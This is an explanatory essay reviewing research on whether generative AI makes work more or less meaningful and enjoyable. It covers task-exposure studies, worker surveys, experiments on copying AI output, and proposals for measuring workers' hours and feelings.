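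But her belief might have been true before the machine existed. If nobody else could have translated those texts, the machine made a true belief false rather than correcting a mistaken one. Keeping the machine secret would preserve her feeling that the work was meaningful, but the belief behind it would still be false. Someone who cares only about well-founded meaning would therefore say she lost it when the machine was invented, and would see little point in secrecy.

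Exaggerated publicity is easier to judge. If a launch video convinces a worker that a machine can do her job when it can't, she loses meaning she was entitled to find in her work, and that loss counts on either view.

### Whether people get used to it

The harm could be quite small if she stops minding after a while. If the lost meaning is worth $8 an hour, over 1,600 hours a year she loses $12,800 worth. The total is $25,600 if she stops minding after two years, and $256,000 if she minds for the remaining twenty years of her career.

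There is little evidence on which is more likely. Earlier research found that people generally don't get used to unemployment, but the translator still has her job. Nikolova and colleagues mention an experiment in which access to ChatGPT raised job satisfaction, but the effect was gone two weeks later. That was a gain, and a loss of purpose might not fade so quickly.

She could also find the missing meaning somewhere else. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, says a common reply to worries about AI and meaningful work is that people can get what work gives them from other, often better activities. Plenty of people happily knit jumpers that a factory could make better and more cheaply, but few of them trained for ten years believing that other people needed their jumpers.

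That kind of investment also matters in the discussion about mathematicians. One participant asked whether people would want to ban AI, so that others would need them, if it had always solved all the problems in their field. The participant who had brought up Mozart and Salieri agreed that such a ban would be hard to justify, because nobody in that world would have spent decades preparing for work that AI then took over. On this view, much of the loss falls on one generation, and people who enter the field later will choose it knowing what AI can do.

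This is more reassuring if AI leaves other fields where newcomers can still be needed. Another participant wouldn't consider keeping AI out of any single field, but worried about grandchildren who want to do meaningful work but are born into a world with no interesting problems left.

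## Is AI reaching the tasks that people enjoy?

People who expect AI to improve working life often expect it to take the dull tasks and leave the interesting ones. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) models this idea formally, assuming that workers care about how fulfilling each task is, as well as about income and leisure. If AI mainly takes over drudgery, workers can move their time to more fulfilling tasks and end up better off, even if they produce no more than before. By the same reasoning, they would end up worse off if AI mainly took the fulfilling tasks.

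Until recently, researchers could study only which tasks AI might do and which ones workers wanted it to do. They now also have fairly detailed evidence on which tasks people use it for.

### Are exposed tasks more enjoyable?

The most direct evidence comes from *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, in which Ranjit and colleagues asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks that they knew well from their own jobs. The tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. For each task, workers used a five-point scale to rate how far they agreed with 33 statements, such as that it made them feel "happy and positive".

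Because 171 tasks can't represent the whole economy, the researchers also had a language model, GPT-4o, role-play a worker in each occupation and rate 10,131 tasks. They measured exposure with an index that links patented AI inventions to work tasks, and counted a task as exposed if it scored above the 75th percentile. They compared the model's ratings of 3,179 exposed and 2,349 less exposed tasks, all from computer-based work, adjusting for differences between occupations and sectors.

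They highlighted a gap only if it was statistically significant and at least 0.1 points wide. Seven of the 33 statements passed:

| What the statement was about | Exposed minus less exposed, in points | Did workers' own ratings agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Needing new ideas or creativity | +0.29 | No |
| Feeling happy and positive | +0.13 | Yes |
| Freedom in how to do the task | +0.11 | Yes |
| Benefiting from in-person contact | −0.23 | Yes |
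| Responding to other people's emotions | −0.21 | Yes |
| Building relationships | −0.15 | Yes |
| Feeling socially supported | −0.11 | Yes |

An art director's first layout for a design is a typical exposed task, while counselling students and mentoring new academics are less exposed.

The creativity gap is the largest of the seven but the least certain, because it was the only one that did not replicate when Ranjit and colleagues used the human ratings alone. They suggest that workers underestimated how novel their tasks were and that the model drew finer distinctions. But these workers do the tasks for a living, and the model may associate words like "design" with creativity. The human check is also fairly weak for the other six gaps, because the researchers chose the 171 tasks partly for being exposed, which left fewer unexposed tasks for comparison.

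The model's ratings differed from a worker's by 1.1 points on average, only slightly more than two workers' ratings differed from each other. Random errors of that size mostly cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a consistent bias of an eighth of a point toward exposed tasks would be enough to create the happiness gap. For example, GPT-4o's rating showed strong disagreement with the idea that drafting wills and contracts is pointless, while the lawyers' ratings were close to neutral. Differences that large were rare, but the researchers acknowledge that the model's ratings were more optimistic than people's in some sectors. The happiness gap also appeared in the workers' own ratings, which is the best reason to take it seriously.

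Even so, the gap is small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen exposed task would have a higher happiness rating than a randomly chosen less exposed one about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. So AI could do many tasks that people dislike as well as many that they enjoy. Ranjit and colleagues argue that a central risk of AI is "mass demoralization" rather than mass unemployment, but a gap this small can't support that claim by itself. Their comparison also counts each task once, regardless of how many people do it, so proposing new biofuel products counts as much as a task that millions of nurses do.

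The statements that didn't pass include the one about whether a task feels "meaningful and worthwhile", the one about a sense of accomplishment and all five about whether the task is pointless. Exposed tasks therefore seem slightly more enjoyable than other tasks but not noticeably more or less meaningful.

If AI took over the exposed tasks, the remaining work would involve more contact with people. Many workers would like that, but others may have chosen a job like programming partly because it involves less contact. In the choice experiment by Maestas and colleagues, workers were willing to accept lower pay to work alone rather than be judged as a team.

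### What workers want AI to take over

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks. They ran the survey between January and May 2025 and called the resulting database WORKBank. After considering whether they enjoyed a task and whether they feared for their job, workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do the task completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

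For 46.1 percent of the tasks, the average answer was above 3 ("moderately"). Few tasks aroused strong feelings on average, with about 7 percent averaging 4 or more and about 6 percent averaging 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting automation, given in 69 percent of favourable answers, was that it would free up time for high-value work. That is a reason to automate a task only if the worker gets to spend the freed time on high-value work.

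Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation between enjoyment and the wish to automate was −0.28, so enjoyment accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in how the tasks rank. The correlation between fear of losing the job and the wish to automate was −0.22. A person can want help with a task they enjoy because it takes a long time, or prefer to keep doing one they hate because they don't trust AI to get it right.

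The most common objection was distrust of AI. In recorded interviews, 28 percent of participants expressed worries or other negative feelings about using AI in their work. Of these, 45 percent doubted its accuracy or reliability, 23 percent feared being replaced, and 16 percent thought it lacked human qualities. Much of the reluctance in WORKBank may therefore have faded as AI has become more reliable since early 2025, but people who were reluctant because they liked the work have less reason to change their minds.

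Artists and designers most clearly wanted to keep their work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1 percent of tasks had an average above 3. One participant wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but added, "No content creation."

To compare these wishes with what AI could do, Shao and colleagues had 52 AI experts rate its ability at each task. They then sorted the tasks into four zones:

| | Workers want AI to do it | Workers would rather it didn't |
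|---|---|---|
| AI can do it | "Green light" | "Red light" |
| AI can't do it yet | Research opportunity | Low priority |

Workers were slightly more likely to want to hand over tasks that AI could do (a correlation of 0.17). This is compatible with the finding that people are slightly happier doing tasks that are exposed to AI, because enjoyment only weakly influences what people want automated. Workers may also be more willing to hand over a task when they have seen AI do it well. The two findings also measure exposure differently, one using experts' opinions of current AI and the other using patents.

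Pointlessness seems to matter more consistently to workers. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) combined the five statements about pointlessness into one score. When that score was one standard deviation higher, workers' wish to hand the task to AI was 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale, and the amount of human involvement they thought necessary was 0.22 lower. The paper shares two authors with *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* and describes the same numbers of workers and tasks, so it shouldn't count as a separate sample.

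Workers tended to see processing loan applications as pointless and planning fundraising events as worthwhile. One nurse saw a clear purpose in ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests but less in recording patients' vital signs. Those records could still save a patient's life, and Ghia and colleagues warn that a task can feel pointless but still be important. A reliable machine could record the vital signs so that the nurse doesn't have to.

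Optimists hope for this kind of automation. But the exposed tasks were not noticeably more pointless than the others, so there is little sign that inventors have focused on the work people most want to give up.

### What AI developers aim for

Shao and colleagues also matched start-ups backed by Y Combinator, an American investor, to the tasks in WORKBank. Of the matches, 41 percent fell in the "red light" and low-priority zones, where workers don't want automation. But the average number of companies per task did not differ significantly between the zones. So the founders seem to have paid little attention to workers' wishes, rather than targeting the tasks that workers wanted to keep.

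Developers also respond to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for comparing AI models. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model a lab that works on whatever raises its score. They ask how much each question should count if the benchmark's designer cares about the benefit to society. In the simplest case, with one question and one way to improve at it, the best weight is

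weight = b · x / (x + r · s)

Here b is how much society values better performance on that question, x is how easily effort improves it, s is how much the score varies by chance, and r is how much the lab dislikes risk. With invented values of b = 4, x = 3 and r · s = 1, the weight is 3. If society gains nothing from better performance, b and the weight are both zero, however easy the improvement is. Most benchmarks take a plain average, which rewards progress on both questions equally.

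To estimate b, Haupt and colleagues used workers' preferences from WORKBank. An AI judge chose the five general work activities, such as analysing data, that each question drew on most. Only 6 percent of the total weight fell on activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as a helper. Between 27 and 29 percent fell on activities where they wanted little or no AI involvement. Mathematics questions matched workers' preferences especially poorly. For each of the 52 in the sample, at least one general-knowledge question was a better match.

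This doesn't show that AI labs are now working on the wrong things. The benchmarks consist of short multiple-choice questions, a type leading models have largely mastered, and the labs have moved on to harder tests. Haupt and colleagues also point out that workers' preferences don't capture what consumers, students and scientists want. Software that is better at mathematics may be very valuable to an engineer's customers even if office workers never asked for it.

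### What people use AI for

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) measured actual use of generative AI in four survey rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, each with about 5,000 American adults. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones they regularly used generative AI to help with. By May 2026, 45 percent of workers were using it for their job.

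People used AI most for reading documents to gather technical information and for preparing research reports. About 61 percent of those who did each task used AI for it. Designing computer systems, analysing data and developing marketing plans also ranked near the top. Nobody in the sample used AI to drive trucks or collect specimens from patients.

Exposure scores predicted these patterns only partly. Depending on the score, they explained between 7 and 44 percent of the variation in use across tasks. A patent-based score, similar in approach to the index that Ranjit and colleagues used, explained 23 percent of the variation across occupations. The table compares actual use with the use that Bick and colleagues predicted from one of the better scores:

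| Task or occupation | Actual use, % | Predicted use, % |
|---|---|---|
| Developing models of systems or products | 55.5 | 27.8 |
| Developing business or marketing plans | 52.1 | 27.8 |
| Preparing medical documents | 14.6 | 27.8 |
| Checking documents for accuracy or compliance | 7.9 | 27.6 |
| Chief executives | 79.7 | 52.4 |
| Special education teachers | 70.9 | 38.6 |
| Data entry keyers | 26.7 | 56.1 |
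| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6 | 54.0 |

The four tasks in the table had almost the same predicted use, but people were about seven times as likely to use AI to develop models as to check documents. People use AI much more for analysis and planning than for form-filling. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules and standard procedures limit its use in clerical work, and that people with more autonomy can adopt it more easily.

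The survey didn't ask whether people enjoyed these tasks or how much of each one they gave to AI, so the finding may be less worrying than it looks for anyone who hoped AI would start with the drudgery. "Preparing research reports" includes both interpreting results and formatting tables. A researcher could truthfully rate report-writing as enjoyable, say they want AI to format the tables, and tell Bick and colleagues that AI helps with reports, without giving up any work they enjoy.

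AI companies' own records aren't clearly a better source than a survey. Shao and colleagues compared WORKBank with conversations on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 percent of use. But this figure isn't adjusted for how many people work in those occupations, and chat records rarely show a user's occupation. OpenAI classified more than 15 percent of ChatGPT messages as editing written materials, although only 2.4 percent of workers have occupations that list editing as a task. Bick and colleagues compared how use was spread across tasks in their survey and in records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and found no correlation above 0.4 between any two sources.

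Whether AI is taking over editing that people enjoy depends a good deal on who the user is. A claims clerk may be glad to hand over a letter, while a novelist might be giving up the best part of the day, yet their chat records could look much the same.

### Who chooses

If workers decide for themselves what to hand over to AI, they will presumably keep much of what they like. Ranjit and colleagues write that managers, vendors and technical teams usually make these decisions, but they base this on earlier research and didn't measure it themselves. The high use of AI among people with jobs that give them autonomy suggests that many workers have a choice.

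Bick and colleagues found that differences between tasks explained only 11 percent of the variation in whether a worker used AI for a given task. Adding differences between individuals raised this to 44 percent. Some people use AI for nearly everything they can, while others doing the same work hardly use it. But these individual differences include differences between employers, so a company that pushes AI on all its staff would look the same in the data as a group of unusually enthusiastic people.

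Managers who decide which tasks go to AI might take workers' enjoyment into account. In experiments with 800 participants, *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work in human-AI task allocation* (2026) found that people who divided tasks between an AI and a human worker balanced performance against how much the worker would enjoy each task. They gave the worker's experience more weight when a task was described as less enjoyable, which suggests that they cared more about sparing workers unpleasant tasks than about leaving them pleasant ones. Their choices also depended on the stakes. Managers with budgets to meet may well be less considerate than these participants were.

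Workers can also choose AI freely and regret the result. Suppose two programmers would each pay $20 a day to keep writing code by hand, and their firm gives a $60 daily bonus to whoever ships more. If both write by hand, each has an even chance of the bonus, worth $30 on average. If only one switches to AI, that programmer wins the bonus every day and is $40 ahead after subtracting the $20 of lost enjoyment, while the other gets nothing. Both therefore switch, which returns them to even chances but leaves each only $10 ahead on average. Nobody ordered them to use AI, and a survey would count both as willing users. Smith, the programmer who misses writing code, describes much the same pressure from teammates.

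The firm's customers may gain more than the $40 a day that the two programmers together lose, so the switch could still be worthwhile overall. But workers may use a tool without preferring the job it leaves them with.

### Why exposure is not a measure of loss

The earlier formula for V, the nonwage value of work, helps to show how far exposure is from a measurement of what workers lose. For someone who keeps the job, the change in V is

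ΔV = Σ (Δhᵢ · vᵢ + h′ᵢ · Δvᵢ)

The first term is the change in hours spent on each task, multiplied by what an hour of that task used to be worth to the worker. The second is the new number of hours multiplied by the change in what each hour is worth. An exposure score indicates which tasks might change, but not by how much or in which direction. The happiness ratings are at best a rough guide to the old vᵢ, and they are in points rather than dollars.

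AI exposure doesn't necessarily reduce the hours people spend on a task. If AI makes drafting cheaper, the hypothetical writer above might get more commissions and spend as many hours drafting as before. If her drafting hours do fall, the outcome depends on what replaces them, as in the earlier examples.

She could also lose out even if her hours stayed the same. Suppose she still spends 25 hours a week on drafting, but now mostly rewrites what AI has produced, and the value of each hour to her falls from $4 to $1. The work is then worth $75 a week less to her. If AI instead helped her get started on drafts, and each hour became worth $7 to her, she would gain $75 a week. Her drafting would have the same exposure score in both cases.

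## Does using AI make work more or less rewarding?

Using AI could lower the value of an hour of the hypothetical writer's drafting from $4 to $1, or raise it to $7. Experiments are the best way to find out which is more likely. Researchers randomly assign some people to work with AI, so that the groups are alike on average, and then ask everyone how the work felt. The answers are ratings rather than dollar amounts, but they show whether AI made the work feel better or worse.

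### Copying from AI and working with it

Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes a study in which Yidan Yin and three other researchers gave about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management a writing task like the ones they do at work. One group wrote unaided, one wrote a draft and then refined it with AI, and one copied and pasted the AI's output.

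People who copied AI output felt nearly 20 percent less ownership of the result than people who wrote without AI. They also found the work nearly 10 percent less meaningful and were nearly 10 percent less confident that they could do it without AI. But they enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the result, by up to 29 percent. People who drafted first and then used AI reported about the same ownership, meaning and confidence as people who wrote without it.

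Copying therefore made the work more enjoyable but less meaningful. Which matters more probably depends on the task. Someone writing a tedious memo may not care that the work feels less meaningful, but a speechwriter might care a great deal.

The percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on how the researchers number the scale. A fall from 5 to 4.5 is 10 percent on a scale that starts at 1. If the same scale started at 0, the fall would be from 4 to 3.5, or 12.5 percent. A 10 percent drop in meaning therefore doesn't show that people lost a tenth of the meaning in their work, or that the loss is equivalent to a 10 percent pay cut.

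*Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster, reports another study, in which 408 participants did a task with AI or by hand. Those who used AI found it less meaningful and felt less ownership, although the difference was smaller among people satisfied with their jobs.

Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, looked more closely at which parts of the work people need to keep. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI. On a second day, the students wrote another story with ChatGPT, in one of three randomly chosen ways:

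| Group | Ideas and outline | Drafting and editing |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | AI, with the student approving | AI, with the student approving |
| Creativity | Student | AI, with the student approving |
| Copilot | Student and AI together | Student and AI together |

On the second day, the confirmation group was the least satisfied with the writing process. These students' average rating of its flexibility had dropped from 5.10 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale, with no comparable drop in the other groups. But when Hosanagar and Ahn compared the changes between groups, the differences in satisfaction and flexibility weren't statistically significant, so the ratings are fairly weak evidence. In essays about the experience, the confirmation group expressed less pride in their stories than the other groups did, and one student felt "super removed from the content of the story."

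The three groups took about the same time, and the confirmation group's stories scored 0.43 points out of seven lower in quality than the copilot group's. In this case, keeping people involved didn't slow the work or lower its quality. The students used GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models, and a better model might well remove the difference in quality. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the difference in satisfaction to last longer, because it comes from people's wish to have a say in what they make. If they are right, employers will have less reason to keep people involved as models improve, even though workers will miss being involved just as much.

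Merely hearing that AI did the creative part has a much smaller effect. In the slogan experiment by Nikolova and colleagues, the AI label lowered the average rating of the task's meaning by only about 0.08 points on a seven-point scale. The effect was statistically significant only when the results from the United States and the Netherlands were combined. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* suggests that such small effects could add up if workers see AI output often. They could also wear off as people get used to it, and one short survey can't show which will happen.

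### Going back to working alone

In the second half of the Penn State experiment, everyone did another writing task without AI. People who had copied the first time were 21 percent less satisfied with their results than people who had written unaided both times, and they still had less confidence and found less meaning in the work. Drafting first and then using AI protected people against the drop in satisfaction.

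Braun (2025), in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, describes four experiments by Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and three colleagues with 3,500 participants, whose tasks included writing an email, a Facebook post and a performance review. Some people used ChatGPT for the first task and worked alone on the second, while others worked alone on both. Afterwards, those who had used ChatGPT reported an 11 percent fall in intrinsic motivation, which is interest in a task for its own sake, and a 20 percent rise in boredom.

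Wu and colleagues think that people feel less in charge of work they do with ChatGPT and so feel less connected to that work. A simpler explanation is that writing a performance review without AI feels slow to someone who has just watched AI produce one in seconds. If so, the effect doesn't show that using AI was a mistake, any more than washing up feeling worse after a dishwasher breaks is a reason not to have had one.

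Yin's results suggest that both explanations are partly right. The extra enjoyment disappeared once people lost the AI, as one would expect from contrast. But people who copied already found the work less meaningful while they still had the AI.

The after-effect matters because most people who use AI still do much of their work without it. A hypothetical worker might use AI for 10 hours a week and work without it for 30. At first, she values each hour at $2, apart from her pay. AI raises the value of the 10 hours to $3 each but makes the other 30 feel duller, lowering their value to $1.50 each. She gains $10 a week from the hours with AI and loses $15 from the rest. If her employer asked only about the tasks she does with AI, she would truthfully say AI had improved them, and the employer would not learn about the larger loss.

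This may overstate the problem, because the researchers measured people's feelings very soon after they stopped using AI. The boredom could be gone by the next morning. It would also matter less to someone who never had to do the task without AI again.

### Relief and help

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which access to ChatGPT temporarily raised job satisfaction. According to Nikolova and colleagues, the participants were 444 professionals doing realistic writing tasks, and those who could use ChatGPT worked faster and produced better writing.

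They also became more confident in their abilities, while the people who copied in Yin's experiment became less confident. The two results may be compatible, because Yin's team asked specifically about doing the task without AI. People with a good tool can feel more capable in general even as they feel less able to work without it.

AI can also make unfamiliar work less frustrating. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. Students with AI reported enjoying the learning more and scored higher on a test. They spent less of their time writing and more reading and looking for information. A week later, students who had used AI as a tutor still scored higher, but the advantage had faded for those who had let AI write for them.

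The participants were students in a timed exercise, not employees, and some may just have been glad to write less. But a new employee who has to learn a subject quickly is in a similar position, and could enjoy the job more with AI as a patient tutor. In the workplace studies that Nikolova and colleagues review, less experienced workers also tend to gain the most in output and quality, at least on fairly straightforward tasks.

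### What happens in real jobs

Experiments this short can't show what happens to people who use AI every day for months. A large workplace trial could, if researchers asked participants about their work. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft and 66 large firms gave Copilot, an AI tool built into Microsoft's office software, to some workers at random. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) used software records to track more than 7,000 workers in the trial. Such records can show that someone spends less time on email, for example, but not whether they like what they do instead.

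In *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, Giuntella, König and Stella (2025) used German panel data, which follow the same people for years, to compare changes in satisfaction between occupations more and less exposed to AI from 2000 to 2020. This method is called difference-in-differences. For example, if satisfaction rose by 0.1 points in the more exposed occupations and by 0.2 points in the others, the estimated effect of AI would be −0.1. The estimate is right only if satisfaction would have changed by the same amount in both groups without AI. The economists found no sign that the groups' satisfaction had been diverging before AI became widely available, which supports that assumption.

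Giuntella, König and Stella (2025) found no sizeable harm to the wellbeing or mental health of workers exposed to AI. Workers' health may even have improved, perhaps because their jobs became less physically demanding. Yet in an earlier version (2023), they had reported that exposed workers became less satisfied with their lives and jobs and more worried about job security. The later version deserves more weight, but the change suggests that the result depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Nikolova and colleagues add that people in the 2025 study who worked directly with AI had slightly lower wellbeing. The data end before ChatGPT existed, so they can't show what it is like to write or program with current AI.

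*AI and Worker Well-being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) measures people's own use of AI rather than their occupation's exposure to it. In nationally representative data from Finland for 2018 to 2023, employees who used AI more were no more or less satisfied with their jobs, but they were more engaged in their work, especially if AI was an essential part of it. AI may not have caused the higher engagement, since enthusiastic employees may be quicker to take up new tools.

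Studies also disagree about whether people who use AI more are more or less satisfied with their lives, though they agree about the size of the difference. In a 2026 survey of American workers, *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* counted the tasks for which each person used AI. It found that people with a count one standard deviation higher had life satisfaction 0.11 standard deviations higher, after adjusting for occupation, income, working from home and other factors. Before those adjustments, AI use accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in life satisfaction.

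In contrast, *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* found that, among more than 8,000 employees in the European Union, those with more exposure to AI at work were slightly less satisfied with life. Exposure included software that assigns people's work and tracks them automatically. A worker might welcome AI that drafts a report but resent AI that times their work, so a single measure of "AI at work" can hide opposite effects.

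Industrial robots offer an earlier comparison. In the European study that Gans uses, Milena Nikolova, Femke Cnossen and Boris Nikolaev found a 3.5 percent fall in meaning and less autonomy among workers. That fall in meaning is much smaller than the nearly 10 percent drop in Yin's experiment, although the two studies used different scales. One reason may be that an average across whole industries includes many people whose tasks the robots never touched, while everyone in Yin's copying group had to copy.

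A much-quoted 2024 paper on materials scientists should not count as evidence on this question. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that an AI tool had made scientists at a large company far more productive but left 82 percent of them less satisfied with their work. The result was memorable because it matched people's fears about AI and creative work. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings.

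Workers are often positive about AI's effect on their work when asked directly. In a survey of more than 1,500 American workers by ZipRecruiter, an online job marketplace, 52.6 percent said that AI had made work more enjoyable and 5.5 percent said the opposite (Wilson, 2026, *Does AI make work more enjoyable?*). ZipRecruiter's economist thinks that AI removes "friction" and lets people focus on the parts of work they like.

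The same survey found that 30.5 percent of workers want less AI in their next job. Even if that includes everyone who said AI had made work less enjoyable, it leaves 25 percent of workers who want less AI but didn't say that. Some may fear for their jobs or be tired of rising expectations. Others may be like Yin's copying group, who enjoyed the task more but found it less meaningful. ZipRecruiter's question about enjoyment wouldn't have measured that loss of meaning.

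### Programmers, writers and artists

National averages include many people who hardly use AI or don't much care about the tasks it does. Programmers, translators and artists are more likely to have spent years training for those tasks.

In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), programmers mainly associated AI with working faster and having less work to do. Nearly half disagreed that it made work more fulfilling, and on average they were neutral about whether it improved their motivation. However, someone who says that AI adds no fulfilment may not think that it takes any away. The programmers also reported using AI for monotonous tasks, which they were probably glad to hand over.

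These answers are consistent with the experiences of both Smith, who grieves for the coding, and Rinaldi, who finds the creative side of programming better and the problem-solving worse. The same tool can improve the job for a programmer who likes having ideas and seeing them work, and ruin it for one who likes working out the details.

Zhang and Amos studied a similar division in art. They interviewed digital artists and identified two common ways of working with AI, according to Nikolova and colleagues. In "prompting", the artist writes instructions and the AI makes the picture. In "mending", the artist corrects what the AI has made. Zhang and Amos then ran three experiments, in which 157, 166 and 379 Americans judged descriptions of these jobs and of a job without AI.

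In Zhang and Amos's study, people read descriptions of creative work and expected both jobs with AI to be less meaningful, mainly because they offered less autonomy and less chance to use one's skills. The difference was largest among people who care most about the work itself. However, participants were judging imaginary jobs, and people may be bad at predicting what they would get used to. Translators are familiar with correcting AI output, which they call post-editing, but these results may not apply to their daily work because the study described creative work.

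Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, surveyed 201 Americans and 250 people in Britain who used AI at least twice a week. Each person described one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, most often writing or visual art, and rated how they had felt while making each. The ratings are averages on seven-point scales.

| | US, alone | US, with AI | UK, alone | UK, with AI |
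|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | 4.93 | 4.08 | 4.81 | 4.21 |
| Positive feelings | 5.49 | 4.56 | 5.47 | 4.56 |
| Feeling authentic | 6.14 | 4.95 | 6.21 | 4.97 |
| Guilt | 1.48 | 2.16 | 1.41 | 1.84 |

The gaps in motivation are 0.50 and 0.41 standard deviations of the difference between each person's two ratings. If those differences follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the people were less motivated when they used AI. Guilt rose but stayed low, so few of them can have felt very guilty.

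These gaps are large compared with those in the national surveys, but AI may not have caused them. People choose when to use AI, and they may avoid it on the projects they care about most. In the British sample, people felt that work they had made with AI contained much less of their love than work they had made without it (3.92 against 5.60). Carson and colleagues treat this as a result of using AI, but it could just as well be the reason people used it. Most of the works in the American sample were also unpaid. A professional illustrator might mind using AI less, because some commissions are dull anyway, or more, because the client now expects it every time.

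### What makes the difference

Much of the disagreement between experiments and surveys comes from who chooses how to use AI. An experiment may require people to paste an AI's answer into their work when they would never choose to, whereas survey respondents who dislike AI may have avoided it and so have little to complain about. Short experiments therefore probably overstate the harm to workers who are free to choose, and surveys may make AI look better than it would if everyone had to use it.

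Free choice doesn't protect people completely, though. In Yin's experiment, people enjoyed copying more than the alternative while they were doing it. Someone who copies every afternoon, because it is pleasant and saves effort, could end up with a job that means little to them. They might not realize that copying was the cause, since no single afternoon made much difference.

How rewarding work is also depends on which tasks the person still does. IESE Insight's *How to preserve the meaning of work in the digital era* gives the example of Maya, a copywriter who loved thinking up slogans and now mostly checks a machine's. The article summarizes a 2026 review of research on technology and meaningful work, which found that technology adds or removes meaning mainly through its effects on autonomy, the use of skills, feedback and relationships. Maya lost the use of her skills, while Jay, a delivery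 driver in the same article, first gained autonomy from apps that let him choose his hours and then lost it when their algorithms pushed him to take jobs at all hours.

Checking an AI's work can be meaningful. In research by Sadeghian and others, cited by Nikolova and colleagues, people judged imaginary jobs with AI as more meaningful when they took part in decisions and were accountable for the outcome than when they only monitored the machine. For example, an editor who can reject a draft and change its argument has more control over the result than someone who only looks for typos. Hosanagar and Ahn also suggest that simply approving AI output may be fine for routine work that nobody finds satisfying.

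The time AI saves can matter as much as how it changes the task. Wilson describes a 2026 working paper by Donghyun Suh and Samil Oh, who found that AI cut Korean workers' hours by 3.8 percent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The time saved had almost no link to output because workers took it as leisure on the job. Measuring only output would therefore miss the benefit to workers, who had a slightly easier week.

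Workers may not get to keep the extra hour and a half once employers notice it. Half of those in ZipRecruiter's survey said their employers now expected them to be more productive, so the time may go to checking more AI output.

Experience seems to make using AI less rewarding in some cases and more rewarding in others. Carson and colleagues cite research in which experts who used AI for creative work lost more of their sense of ownership and agency than novices did, probably because AI displaced the skills and judgement they had built their identities on. Novices have less to lose and may welcome the help. Yet in ZipRecruiter's survey, 76.5 percent of senior leaders said AI had improved their satisfaction with work, compared with 39.8 percent of entry-level employees.

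Seniority is different from expertise in the task that AI takes over. Most senior leaders stopped doing the craft themselves long ago, and they can choose which of their remaining chores to hand to AI. ZipRecruiter points instead to training, which 83.5 percent of the leaders had received, compared with 45.3 percent of the entry-level workers. Training might help, but it would do little for a junior copywriter who already knows how to use the tool and had hoped to write the slogans themselves.

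## How could we tell whether a deployment costs more than it gains?

Even if ratings show that people like drafting more than checking an AI's drafts, an employer can't tell from them whether the switch was worth making, because the savings are in dollars and the ratings are in points. To compare the two, the employer has to know how many hours each task takes, how workers feel during those hours, and how much money would make up for the difference.

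Suh and Oh's Korean survey, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, comes closest to this. In mid-2025, 5,512 workers picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation. Those who used AI reported how it had changed their weekly hours and output on each task, and workers also rated whether each task gave them a sense of fulfilment. Suh and Oh calculate a worker's total fulfilment by multiplying the hours spent on each task by its rating and adding up the results. V, the nonwage value of work, is the same kind of sum.

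But they did not estimate how much fulfilment is worth. They also gave each task a single rating, so they could detect that a writer was spending fewer hours drafting, but not that a writer who drafted as much as before had come to hate it. More than a third of AI users said their output had fallen, but without a comparison group we don't know how many would have produced less anyway. An employer that decides when its staff get AI can measure its effects more reliably.

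### Recording hours and feelings

The employer first lists the ten or twenty tasks that make up the job, and staff log their hours on each. The log should include idle time, because some of the time AI saves may turn into rest. Among the Korean users, the share of work time spent on breaks and other leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points.

Asking people how much they enjoy a task in general is a poor way to find out how it feels to do. *National Time Accounting* (Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues, 2009) explains that people answer from a theory of how much they ought to enjoy the activity, worry about what the interviewer will think, and give too much weight to the best, worst and last moments. Someone answering an employer's questionnaire has even more reason to worry about how the answers will be received.

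It is better to ask about particular occasions. Prompting people at random moments is the most accurate method, but it is expensive and keeps interrupting them. The main alternative is the Day Reconstruction Method, in which people fill in an episode-by-episode diary, as the 909 women mentioned earlier did. *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004), which introduced the method, found that their diaries closely matched established results from random prompts. Krueger and colleagues note that tiredness is lowest around noon under both methods, although people might expect it to rise steadily through the day. So the diaries seem to record the day people had and not just their beliefs about days in general.

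The full diary took 45 to 75 minutes, and participants got $75 for it. Few employers would pay for that every few months, but they could copy a telephone version that Krueger's team also developed. It covers people's feelings during only three randomly chosen 15-minute periods of the previous day.

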